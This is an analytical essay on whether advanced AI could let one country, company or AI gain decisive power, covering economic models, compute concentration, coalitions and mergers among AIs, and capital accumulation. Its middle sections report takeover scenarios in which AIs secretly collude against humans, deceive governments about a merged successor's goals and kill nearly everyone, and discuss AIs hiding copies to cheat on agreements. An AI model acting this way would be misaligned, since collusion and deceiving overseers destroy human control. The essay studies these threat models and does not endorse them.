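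Davidson replied that copying is a kind of research, made easier by the clues the copier starts with. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying about as much, provided the copiers have AIs as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo was imagining copiers who had no AIs, or AIs six months behind, and Davidson granted that they might well be too slow. But Davidson expects the self-improvement of AI software to level off while industry still has years of fast growth ahead, which would give other countries time to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks that by then the leader could already own more than half of the world's useful physical capital. They now disagree mainly about how quickly robots and factories could double in number. There is no direct evidence on that, because no industry yet reproduces itself without human labour.

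A company that keeps its inventions secret also gives up revenue, and competitors who sell theirs can use the proceeds to buy more chips. The company can avoid some of this loss by selling a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

### The danger of setting a precedent

A trading bloc that outgrew everyone else could later split, and its larger part could then outgrow the smaller. Bostrom's hundred conspirators faced the same problem, and fear of such a split might stop the bloc from forming at all.

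Davidson gives four reasons why it might not. People sometimes take such risks, as coup plotters do. Members of a bloc united by an ideology, such as democracy, may not expect a similar cause to divide them later. AI might let the members make binding promises. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other. He finds the reasons about ideology and government the most convincing. The one about government assumes that it could still control its richest companies, which is less certain if a few of them produce most of the country's output.

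He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined effort to prevent copying, and he doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He deliberately left out military action, and has since agreed that he should have dealt with nuclear deterrence, which already protects Russia from the United States despite America's much larger economy. He answers that an enormous economic lead would eventually bring the technology to disarm a nuclear power. If so, growth alone would not give the leader the final say, because the leader would still have to use or threaten force.

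### A model with copying built in

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled the contest between copying and the forces that widen a lead. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- Δx, in the quality of their AI technology;
- Δz, in how widely they use it;
- Δh, in the hardware available to run it;
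- Δκ, in other capital per person.

All are logarithms, so zero means the blocs are level. The gap in income per person is Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz). The leader begins with temporary advantages. Once they have faded and while hardware is plentiful, the main gaps change at these rates:

Δx′ = λₓΔx + βΔz

Δz′ = λ_zΔz + ρΔx

Δh′ = λₕΔh + μΔy

Each λ measures how a gap affects its own growth. If λₓ is −0.14, copying halves the technology gap in about five years. If λₓ is positive, the leader's AI helps it build better AI faster than the follower can copy it. The other coefficients measure how the gaps affect one another. Wider use of AI provides experience that improves it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

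With plentiful hardware, a lead fades only if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ. If both λs are −0.2, for example, each gap would close on its own, and λₓλ_z is 0.04. The lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since βρ is then 0.01, but it grows if both are 0.3, since βρ is then 0.09. A country can therefore extend its lead without self-improving AI if use and quality feed each other strongly enough.

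When hardware is scarce, another term holds back the use of AI, and the leader learns only from the AIs it has the hardware to run. If other capital adjusts quickly, the lead fades only when λₓ + λₕ + μ is negative and λₓ(λₕ + μ) is greater than βμ. Scarcity slows the leader but can protect its lead, because its higher income lets it buy hardware that the follower can't afford. Slow adjustment of other capital adds a condition when hardware is scarce, but only delays the widening of the income gap when hardware is plentiful.

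#### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with coefficients drawn at random from wide ranges in which every value was equally likely. Each run covered 20 years, and the leader's initial advantages lasted between 3 and 24 months. Sytsma paid particular attention to runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

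| Initial advantages last | Other capital adjusts | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays under 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | quickly | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | slowly | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | quickly | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | slowly | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
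| 24 months | quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start widened the final gap in income per person but hardly changed how often the lead faded, which was about a fifth of the time. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people and 100 times the income per person of the rest of the world would have about 81 per cent of world output.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included AI that reinforced its own progress. The main cause was reinvesting income in hardware in 80 of the others, and the loop between use and quality in the remaining two. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI and 14.5 years without it.

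These figures depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so they don't show a 50 per cent chance of dominance. Sytsma drew λₓ from between −0.30 and 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, and in this model the lead always grows when λₓ is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a growing lead by assumption. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of the rest. Someone who puts the chance of a positive λₓ at one in five should therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 20 per cent of the time. Sytsma set the top of the range partly by assuming that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software would survive copying, and how much would survive is much of what Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about.

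#### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tested two responses, which began when the leader's income per person reached five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and supply chains to slow its research and its use of AI. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI products out of other markets. The table shows the share of 100-fold gaps that each response prevented within the 20 years.

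| Response | Self-reinforcing AI? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | yes | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Denial | no | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment | no | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing AI and 6.9 years without it. Acting earlier generally helped, and early strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps even with self-reinforcing AI. The high success rates without self-reinforcing AI come from only about 80 runs. Sytsma also sets these policies from outside the model, without asking how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income per person could cut the leader off from its suppliers.

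The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, that it obeys its operators, and that each bloc makes a single product and saves a constant share of its income. Sytsma finds that dominance is still possible even if AI replaces workers imperfectly, though the timing would probably change.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the coefficients never change. Copying might become more rewarding as the gap widens, which Sytsma notes could turn an endlessly growing lead into a very large but limited one. The second is that the blocs don't trade goods with each other, so the model omits the channel through which Davidson expects technology to spread to places like Germany's factories.

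### Who has the computing power

AI computing power is already much more concentrated than economic output. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. In November 2026 it reported that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, projected to rise to 141,000 by early 2028.

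China can't easily make up the difference on its own. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Anyone can buy an Nvidia chip and take it apart, but copying has been slow because making one requires equipment and materials that the export controls restrict.

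Finished chips are harder to keep from a rival. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Legal sales could add far more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

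The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* examines whether AI could make some countries much richer than the rest, as the Industrial Revolution did. It also presents technology exports as a means to global dominance. Exports may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but to outgrow those countries in the way Davidson describes, the United States would have to withhold much of the technology its government now hopes to sell.

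The United States is further from having half of the world economy than its share of computing power suggests. Chips can supply the mental work, but a machine economy also needs mines, power stations and factories, most of which are in other countries.

### Unclaimed resources in space

A lead based on better technology may not last, because followers can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of what is possible. Davidson argues that resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the rest. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output when collecting that energy becomes practical, and takes 90 per cent of what is available. Other countries might later match its technology, but they would still have only a tenth of the energy.

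In this example, the country is already dominant, and space helps it stay that way. To become dominant through space, a country with, say, 60 per cent of world output would have to take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Davidson thinks that is plausible if the first to arrive can shut out the rest, but he doesn't claim to know. Other countries would have a strong reason to stop such a country while they still could, unless it convinced them that it would respect their sovereignty.

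### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds the idea "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then control nearly all the world's mental work. But it would still need more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion, before a rival caught up.

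The company couldn't buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it started with $1 trillion worth and had nine months. If the machines doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion worth. If they doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion worth. He later decided that the race should start when AI software stops improving rapidly, since the company would by then have much better AI to design its machines. That makes monthly doubling more plausible, but he still thinks the company would probably fail.

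A company would have one advantage over a country, because its managers could turn down any sale that helped competitors catch up. But it would depend on suppliers who could bargain hard. For instance, ASML might refuse a poor offer and wait six months for the second-place company to make a better one.

No AI developer is close to owning most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosures about its data centres that the company's computing power is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, and most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI development. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Several of them develop AI themselves and would have little reason to sell a competitor the chips it needed to make them irrelevant. The leading company's own government would also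 have reason to intervene, because factories that can double every month could be turned to making weapons.

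## Whether many powerful AIs would stay separate or combine

If no AI succeeds in an early attack and no country or company outgrows the rest, several powerful AIs could exist side by side. This multipolar world could still end, either because one AI defeats the others or because they join together.

Weaker AIs can guard against defeat by forming a coalition. Suppose four AIs hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of the world's power, and the larger side wins any fight. The leader can beat any one of its rivals, but the three together have 60 per cent and would win. Even if the smallest stays out, the other two have 45 per cent, which is still enough to beat the leader. In a talk on worlds with many AIs, the researcher Beren Millidge (2025) stressed the difference between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody".

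European states formed coalitions of this kind against Louis XIV and Napoleon, though Napoleon defeated several before losing to one. Such coalitions don't always form. The rest of the world combined is stronger than the United States, but many of the strongest countries are its allies, presumably because they don't expect it to conquer them.

Balancing against the leader takes foresight, because the leader needs only one partner to win. If it recruits the smallest AI, the two have 55 per cent. The smallest should refuse, since after winning it would be left alone with an AI that can beat it, but it has to think that far ahead. The rivals must also communicate well enough to agree on who will do what.

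The rivals also need time to combine against the leader. If the leader's power doubles every six months and its three rivals' power doubles every year, the leader overtakes all three combined after seven months. If the doubling times are one month and two months, this takes five weeks. Balancing could therefore work well among AIs that grow at similar rates and fail if one suddenly speeds up.

A coalition can also become permanent. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, two American companies that are each a month behind the leader merge to catch up. The government later makes the leader sell most of its computing power to the merged company. This balancing stops one company from dominating but leaves fewer companies.

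### Companies without office politics

Large companies can spread the cost of a factory or a design over more sales. But they stop growing largely because it is hard to get people with different aims to work together. Managers hide bad news, departments fight over budgets, and some employees do as little as they can. These problems grow faster than the number of employees.

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that a company could avoid nearly all internal coordination problems if its workers were AIs loyal to its chief executive. It could then keep growing long after a human company would have stopped. As far as Dai could see, an economy would be most efficient if copies of a single AI ran everything.

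Some of the gain would come from merging monopolies. Suppose one company makes the only good robot chip, at a cost of $20, and another makes the only good robot, which needs one chip and has no other costs. At $100 nobody buys a robot, and each $1 cut in the price brings in one more customer. If each company sets its own most profitable price, the chip sells for $60 and the robot for $80. Twenty people buy one, and the companies make a combined profit of $1,200. A merged company would charge $60 for the robot, sell 40 and make $1,600. The two companies could try to reach the same result by contract, but each would have a reason to mislead the other about its costs, whereas copies of one AI with the same goals could ask each other and trust the answer.

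Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling but raised several problems in the comments. In his experience, people in large companies struggle partly because the overall plan is too complicated to explain to them, and loyalty doesn't solve that. Dai answered that a giant company could run its divisions almost as separate businesses and intervene only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem.

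Shah also expected competition law to keep companies from growing too powerful, so he worried more about governments. Dai thought that countries which put their whole economies under one AI would pull ahead, and that the others would have to follow or lose influence. He admitted that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, also on theoretical grounds.

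Even if Dai is right, his argument doesn't show that a singleton would form. If the United States and China each put its economy under its own AI, two giant organisations would replace thousands of companies. A singleton would then require one side to gain a large lead or the two to reach an agreement.

### Copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an organisation of copies might work. His workers are uploads, like Hanson's. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads who are each willing to be deleted to further the group's aims.

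Such a group could save an upload at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Since a new copy from the same saved state would soon replace each one, a copy's loyalties would have little time to drift. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, uploads who refused deletion might not earn enough to pay for theirs.

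Superorganisms would also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would find that horrifying, but a superorganism could use the spoils of war to build hardware and replace its losses with copies.

Hanson was not persuaded, and observed in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are common in small groups and rare in large ones. A firm's employees share more values than a nation's citizens do. Copies that learn different jobs will change in different ways, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. If the group keeps resetting every copy to a single version, that version may be decent at every job but worse at each than a specialist.

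Hanson also thought that property rights and contracts could provide most of the gains. An upload could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. The superorganism would need property rights anyway to protect itself from other groups, and extending them to its own members would take little extra effort. He concluded that Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of uploads would be somewhat larger than human ones.

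Hanson's point about specialists is weaker for AIs than for uploads. Dai expects that copies of an AI could specialise and still keep the same values, which would let their organisation grow larger than one made of uploads. Millidge adds that AIs could pass their internal states directly to one another instead of compressing their thoughts into words. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer a province had to worry that the general would want the throne, but an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If the copies did keep the same goals, this would remove much of what has limited the size of empires.

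### Why two rivals might merge

AIs with different goals need some other reason to combine, and avoiding a destructive war could be one. Suppose AIs A and B hold 100 units of resources between them. A would win a war with 60 per cent probability, and the war would destroy 20 units, leaving 80 for the winner. By fighting, A would get 0.6 × 80 = 48 units on average and B would get 0.4 × 80 = 32. Both would do better by splitting the original 100 units 60/40 without a fight. They would also both prefer any other split that gives A between 48 and 68 units to fighting.

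The split lasts only while each side's chance of winning stays the same. Suppose both AIs know that A's chance will rise to 90 per cent next year. A could then expect 72 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 60. B could then get at most 28, less than the 32 it can expect from fighting now. Unless A can commit now to a lasting deal, B has a reason to attack at once, even though such a deal would leave both better off. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein left bargaining out of their model for a similar reason.

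*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, which requires negotiating and enforcing contracts, or merge, which brings the usual problems of managing a larger company. AIs might avoid those problems by creating a third AI to pursue both their goals. They could agree on its design, build it where both can watch, gradually hand over their resources, and then shut themselves down so that, if all went to plan, neither would be left to break the deal.

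### What the successor would do

Let U_A measure how well an outcome satisfies A, and U_B how well it satisfies B. The successor could choose whatever makes

0.6U_A + 0.4U_B

as large as possible. This works very well when the AIs want different things. Say A assigns 90 per cent of the value to Earth and 10 per cent to space, and B does the reverse. If they divided both places equally, each would get half of what it wanted. The successor would use Earth for A's goals and space for B's, and each would get 90 per cent.

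If two AIs merge into a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their goals, a weight of 40 per cent may be worth much less than it seems when both want the same resources. Suppose A, with 60 per cent of the weight, wants paperclips, B wants staples, and each values the last tonne of steel as much as the first. A tonne of paperclips always adds more to the total than a tonne of staples, so the successor makes only paperclips and B gets nothing. If satisfaction instead rises with the square root of the steel used, 69 per cent of the steel goes to paperclips. If it rises with the logarithm, so that each doubling matters equally, the share is exactly 60 per cent. B would be wise to demand a fixed share of the steel instead of a weight in the sum.

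The weights given to each AI's goals may also have to change over time. Andrew Critch showed that when two agents disagree about the facts, an efficient deal shifts weight towards whichever makes better predictions. Suppose A and B start with weights of 60/40, and A thinks some event is 80 per cent likely while B thinks it is 20 per cent likely. If the event happens, the weights become 86/14. If it doesn't, they become 27/73. Each agrees to this because each expects to gain influence, but an AI with badly mistaken beliefs could end up with almost none.

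### What could get in the way

Rivals may disagree about who would win a war. If A and B each think they have a 60 per cent chance, each will insist on at least 48 units, and they can still find a split. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each will demand at least 56, and no split will satisfy both. They could try to resolve the disagreement by showing each other what they can do. But if A's strength depends on a secret way of attacking B's computers, B can protect itself once A reveals it.

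Each AI must also be sure that the other has really handed over its power. That is difficult because AIs are easy to copy, so A could hide a copy of itself on a computer B doesn't know about. A weaker AI may also be unable to check what a stronger one has put into their successor. Gatlen, in a critique of the AI 2027 scenario, compares this with the used-car market, where buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one.

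Engineers can already combine some models by averaging the numbers set during training, but nobody knows how to identify a model's goals and give them a chosen weight in another model. Gatlen guesses that there is a 90 per cent chance that even a superintelligent AI would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values with 99 per cent accuracy. During that time, another AI might overtake both of the AIs trying to combine.

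Some goals, such as being the most powerful AI, also can't be shared. A lottery might help, because it divides the chance of winning instead of the prize. In Gatlen's example, the stronger of two AIs would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war and the weaker a 10 per cent chance, with a 50 per cent chance that both would be destroyed. If they instead held a lottery with odds of 80 to 20 in the stronger's favour and deleted the loser, each would double its chance of survival. But the loser would have a strong reason to cheat, and there would be no stronger power to stop it.

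Human control could also keep AIs from merging. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that if people can shut an AI down or change its goals, it seemingly can't merge with an AI that doesn't answer to those people. It might then lose out to AIs that are free to merge. Its owners could try to join the negotiations, but they would have to negotiate at human speed and might not understand what they were agreeing to.

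### Consensus-1

The scenario *AI 2027* includes a merger of this kind in one of its two endings. By 2028 an American AI, Agent-5, and a weaker Chinese one, DeepCent-2, each pursue goals their makers never intended. They secretly agree to help each other against the humans. The following year, on their advice, the two governments end an arms race by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve both countries, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

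The replacement happens gradually, under international inspection, which is meant to make cheating dangerous. If America broke the agreement when 30 per cent of its chips were already running Consensus-1, it would have to fight those chips as well as all of China's forces. This is a clever answer to the problem of trust, but it assumes that both sides can identify Consensus-1's real goals. The humans in the story can't, and DeepCent-2 might not be able to either, since Agent-5 is much more capable.

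In the other ending, the American company stops using Agent-5's predecessor after finding signs that it is working against the company. The two governments discuss merging their AI projects in December 2027 but reach no agreement, because neither trusts the available technology to make the other keep its word.

The AI Futures Project used Consensus-1 differently in its later scenario. Three AIs divide outer space. The Chinese Deep-2 gets 50 per cent, its ally Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3, which works for the United States and its friends, gets 25 per cent. Consensus-1 enforces the bargain and lets each AI pursue its own goals. It needs special chips that take nearly a year to make. The world has to shut down about 90 per cent of its AI computing power for the first few months, until inspectors have better ways to catch cheating.

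Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but it gets only a quarter because it cares about the people who would die and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. The terms of a merger can therefore depend on how much each side dreads a war as well as on who would win.

### A singleton by treaty

Larger groups could reach similar agreements. Bostrom thought that a singleton might still form after a multipolar transition, partly because advanced AI could make treaties easier to monitor and enforce. For the monitoring, Shulman proposed that each party contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which could go anywhere and test anyone. The teams could send only short, public messages, so no inspector could pass on secrets in code. Afterwards, the inspectors would return to an earlier saved state and forget what they had seen. A country could then let them in without giving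 its military secrets to its rivals. If enough parties joined, the inspection system would become a singleton.

They might accept something so intrusive because the alternative could be worse. Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that unrestrained competition could gradually eliminate everything we value, and that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent this. Shulman expected uploads to see the same danger and try to form a singleton before they spread into space, because it would be too late to form one afterward.

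Millidge calls the singleton a "fixed point", because a world that gets there is unlikely to leave. Even a small yearly chance of unification makes it likely over a long enough time. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of staying divided for 500 years is less than 1 per cent. But he also thinks distance could limit unification. Alpha Centauri is more than four light years away, so an AI there would wait over eight years for a reply from Earth and would have to make most decisions for itself. If its goals drifted from those of the AI on Earth, the two would become separate agents. He also suggests that minds might combine for some purposes and separate again afterwards, as slime mould cells do.

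### One ruler with mixed goals

A merged agent is a single centre of power, but it can serve several sets of values. If AIs A and B merge and the new agent keeps to a 60/40 division between their values, each set has as much influence as it would have had if the two AIs had lived peacefully side by side. But neither side can object after the merger. At the end of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs are fairly but not completely certain that they have built their bargain into the merged agent, Consensus-1. If they have made a mistake, nobody will be strong enough to correct it.

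A merger also has to satisfy only those who could otherwise cause trouble, and the one in *AI 2027* combines two sets of goals and includes nothing for humans. *AGIs as collectives* points out that no single human was clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, but millions of humans together were. Humans have always disagreed about many things, but this has done little to help chimpanzees, so disagreement among AIs may not protect humans either.

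People could still do well from a small share. A commenter on Millidge's talk noted that a staple-loving AI with 1 per cent of the bargaining power might willingly join a mind that cared 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples. One per cent of the Sun's energy is more than 20 million times what reaches the Earth, ample for humanity. But people would need a guarantee of that energy, because a 1 per cent weight in the successor's formula might get them none of it, just as B got no staples.

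## Whether ownership at the time of transition fixes influence for good

If no single agent takes over, machines do nearly all the work, and the law still protects property, influence would depend mainly on who owns the machines. In his 2014 essay on capital accumulation, Christiano argued that each owner's share might then stay the same for a very long time. He called this a crystallization of influence and thought it plausible but far from certain. It would be a break with the past, since the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on who is rich now or on what rich people want.

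### How saving changes shares

Christiano starts from a simple model that he says does not fit the present world. In the model, this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls the resources controls what they produce. If everyone reinvests everything, the economy grows and every share stays the same, but anyone who spends part of the proceeds while the others reinvest everything ends up with a smaller share.

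If an owner earns a return r each year and reinvests a fraction s of it, her holdings grow by a factor of 1 + sr. The ratio between two owners' holdings after t years is therefore

R(t) = R(0) × ((1 + s₁r) / (1 + s₂r))^t,

where R(0) is the ratio at the start. Suppose two groups start equal and both earn 10 per cent a year, but the first reinvests everything and the second only half.

| Year | First group's holdings | Second group's holdings | First group's share |
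|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 | 117 | 11.5 | 91% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 132 | 99% |

After 50 years, the second group owns more than eleven times what it started with, and it has had the benefit of everything it spent along the way. But only 9 per cent of the capital is now used according to its values.

A group's share rises whenever its holdings grow faster than the average. In the example, average growth rises from 7.5 per cent at the start to 9.6 per cent after 50 years, because the first group owns a growing share of the total. The shares stop moving only when nearly everything belongs to owners who save at the same rate. If the second group reinvested 99 per cent instead of half, its share would take more than 2,500 years to fall to 9 per cent. If it reinvested half but returns were 100 per cent a year, as they might be once machines build machines,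 the same fall would take about eight years.

Even in the simple model, an owner keeps her share only if she saves as much as the most patient other owners, who may include people or AIs that value growth for its own sake.

### Why fortunes fade today

Christiano gives four reasons why real fortunes don't behave like this, and argues that machine labour would reverse each of them.

People are the most important resource today, and nobody can choose what the next generation will want. If 1 per cent of people share your values now, that proportion may change by their grandchildren's generation. The owners of machines, however, could probably, in time, choose the machines' values directly. If 1 per cent of the machines share your values and own 1 per cent of everything, they can build 1 per cent of the new machines and give them the same values.

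Most income today goes to workers, so an owner of 1 per cent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 per cent of the world's income. Christiano infers that her influence will decay, but that doesn't quite follow, because her share of capital can still rise. If the world saves a quarter of its income and she saves all of hers, she supplies 1.2 per cent of the new capital. She can't currently get the influence that comes with other people's wages, but in a machine economy she would also own about 1 per cent of the machine workers and collect what they earned.

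Governments tax the rich and give to the poor, which could change who holds influence. Christiano expects machines to gain political representation in at least some states. If 1 per cent of them shared your values, you would have 1 per cent of the votes, and politics would be no more likely to shrink your share of influence than to enlarge it. This is the least convincing of the reversals. If machines could vote, wealthy owners could gain votes by building more of them, so human voters would have an excellent reason to deny machines the vote and keep taxing their owners.

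Finally, owners die, and their heirs and managers never want exactly what the owners wanted. But a machine manager could share its owner's values exactly, and once technology had stabilized, it or its copies could stay in the job indefinitely.

Christiano also considers the objection that owners never capture all the value they create. If the rest is lost, everyone grows more slowly and the shares don't change. If other people capture it, someone with 1 per cent of the world's machines can do 1 per cent of the searching for such windfalls. This is a good answer for an owner with diversified holdings, but less good for one whose whole fortune is in a single firm.

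He worries more that influence could shift a great deal just before it becomes fixed, and that much of it could go to machines with alien values.

### Piketty with robots

In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar conclusion from the study of inequality. Their paper, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, begins with the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. As the rich accumulated hammers and other capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose.

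Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly firms switch between machines and workers when the relative price changes. Suppose capital receives 30 per cent of all income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. In the standard formula, capital's share falls to 18 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises to 38 per cent if it is 2. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that in the United States capital does not easily replace labour. But robots that could do every job would stay useful however many there were, so nearly all income would go to their owners, as in Bostrom's calculation.

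The resulting inequality would be extreme even if nobody saved more than anyone else. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

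About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and it plays almost no part in making or running robots. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines for their underused workers to operate. A country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with. Oil and minerals wouldn't help much, because natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income.

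Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest at the transition or their heirs, and specifically to those who save the most and invest for the very long run. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect the rich to set up trusts that prevent their descendants from spending quickly.

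### Whether wages would really disappear

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way but doubts that it will reach 100 per cent. For that to happen, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must grow without limit while wages don't keep up. Capital keeps growing only if the return on one more machine covers its loss of value plus whatever savers demand for waiting. Fast progress raises that required return because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want another 3 per cent, the next machine must earn 33 per cent, however many machines there already are. If the return drops below that, capital stops growing, perhaps with its share of income at 70 or 80 per cent.

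This is a fair objection to the claim that wages will vanish, but the figure of 30 per cent overstates the obstacle. A chip that loses value because newer chips are cheaper can still do as much computing as before, and next year's investment will buy more computing for the same money.

Selection for patience continues after growth ends, so Albrecht's stopping point does not protect impatient owners. If returns settle at 4 per cent, an owner who needs at least 5 per cent to save rather than spend will run down her capital, and owners content with 4 per cent will buy it.

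Wages could also survive because people like dealing with people. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, gives Patel some evidence for this in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026). In an experiment with real money, people would pay much more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by an AI. When there were 500 copies, they would pay far less for the human print but the same for the AI one. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* similarly predicts that human art will become more valuable as AI art becomes common.

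In his answer to Imas, Trammell imagines asking a Mongolian economist of the distant past what people would buy once machines had made everything plentiful. The economist might have said that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their income on singers. But people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he accepts that it could go either way.

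He adds that someone who never tires of owning more will save more than someone who does, and will end up with most of the wealth. Imas replies that returns would fall if most people had all the capital they wanted, and that the rich would then consume more. They might, but the owners who consumed least would still grow richer relative to the others. If those owners end up deciding what the economy makes, a widespread preference for human baristas won't keep wages high.

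### Large owners, small owners and luck

Christiano's model gives every owner the same return, but in practice large investors do better. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns, because they could hire better managers and had a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel think the gap may grow, because more capital is now in private firms, which most people can't invest in. These firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now, and they include many AI companies.

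A modest gap in returns is enough to change each group's share of capital. Suppose the richest owners hold 10 per cent of all capital and earn 10 per cent a year, everyone else earns 8 per cent, and all of them reinvest everything. The richest will hold 22 per cent after 50 years and 81 per cent after 200. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might narrow the gap by making it cheap to pool small savings or to value private firms, but they see no reason to think that the poor would ever earn higher returns than the rich.

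Luck doesn't average out for an individual owner either. Christiano claims only that shares stay constant in expectation. If two equally patient owners earn returns that vary independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, there is an even chance that after a century one will be at least 6.7 times as rich as the other. They could prevent this by holding the same investments, which is easy for two funds that can buy a slice of everything but hard for a founder with one company.

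How much risk each owner takes also matters. The Kelly rule sets the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth, which is equivalent to maximising its typical long-run growth. For a bet that doubles the stake 60 per cent of the time and loses it otherwise, the rule is to stake 20 per cent of one's wealth each time. After 100 bets, 60 of them won, an investor who follows the rule has 7.5 times her original wealth. One who stakes half his wealth each time earns more on average, but after the same 60 wins he has only 3 per cent of it left.

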